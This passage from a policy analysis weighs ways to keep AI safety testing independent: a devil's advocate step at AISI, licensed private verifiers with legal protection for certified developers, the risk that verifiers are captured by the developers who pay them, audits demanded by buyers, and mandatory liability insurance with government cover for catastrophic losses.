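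Kwak's suggestion of an official "devil's advocate" would be quicker. Before AISI published a reassuring result, someone would have to write the best case that the result was wrong. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing the two sides of a lawsuit listed the weaknesses in their own case. This removed their bias towards their own side and made settling easier. The effect may be smaller among professional testers, but the exercise takes little work and doesn't require anyone to stop talking to developers.

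### Licensed private verifiers

Other reformers would give most of the work to private organisations. Ball, who was a fellow at the non-profit Fathom when he wrote his paper, proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. A certified developer couldn't be sued for damages over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

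Ball argues that a single government regulator is a monopoly and so has little incentive to improve. He also thinks that agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress may not fund them properly even when both parties support their work. The US centre's small, flat appropriation supports his point about funding, but AISI's budget suggests that not every testing body is underfunded. Ball acknowledges that both bodies had hired able experts. He would keep some government testing, since his list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests.

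Legislators have taken up versions of this idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version in which government sets the safety outcomes and private experts check whether companies achieve them.

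AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could then lose customers to a lenient one. Supporters often cite other industries, but not all of these comparisons support their case. A Fortune article (2026) backing the FRONTIER Act notes that drug companies don't get the final say on their own clinical trials and that public companies don't audit their own accounts. But in the United States, a government agency decides whether to approve new drugs, while public companies choose and pay their auditors.

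Ball anticipates this objection. If a verifier were negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $10 million a year and the protection is worth $200 million a year. The developer should then avoid that verifier if using it raises the annual risk of losing the protection by more than five percentage points.

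This would work only if developers believed that the commission would act. If most of the leading companies used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and politicians would face heavy pressure to prevent that. The commission would also have to discover the negligence, and might do so only after a serious accident.

Private verifiers would still be open to the other mechanisms of capture. Legal protection is worth much more to developers than anything AISI can offer, so Stigler's theory predicts that they would try harder to win over whoever grants it. The verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool of experts. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping recent industry employees off the verifiers' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience, but a strict cap could leave a verifier without enough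 skilled staff. If the audit behind it was weak, an official-looking certificate would also give more false assurance than AISI does, since AISI refuses to call any model safe.

Governments could deal with the worst of the conflict by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from an industry levy. Developers would no longer choose their own verifiers, but this would also remove most of the competition that Ball values. Private verifiers look more useful as an addition to government testing than as a replacement for it. They could audit a company's routine safety practices, while government testers kept the work that requires classified knowledge or a body that doesn't depend on customers.

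Pressure for audits could also come from people who would lose money if a model failed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models. The institute's backers include Fathom and an AI insurance company. It has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from executives.

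AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack the data on past losses needed to set prices. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and government cover for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers.

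That cover would weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent the disasters that matter most to AISI. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the insurer pays only the first $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, while everyone else's is $990 million. The insurer would have little reason to pay for the long, expensive tests that might prevent the disaster.
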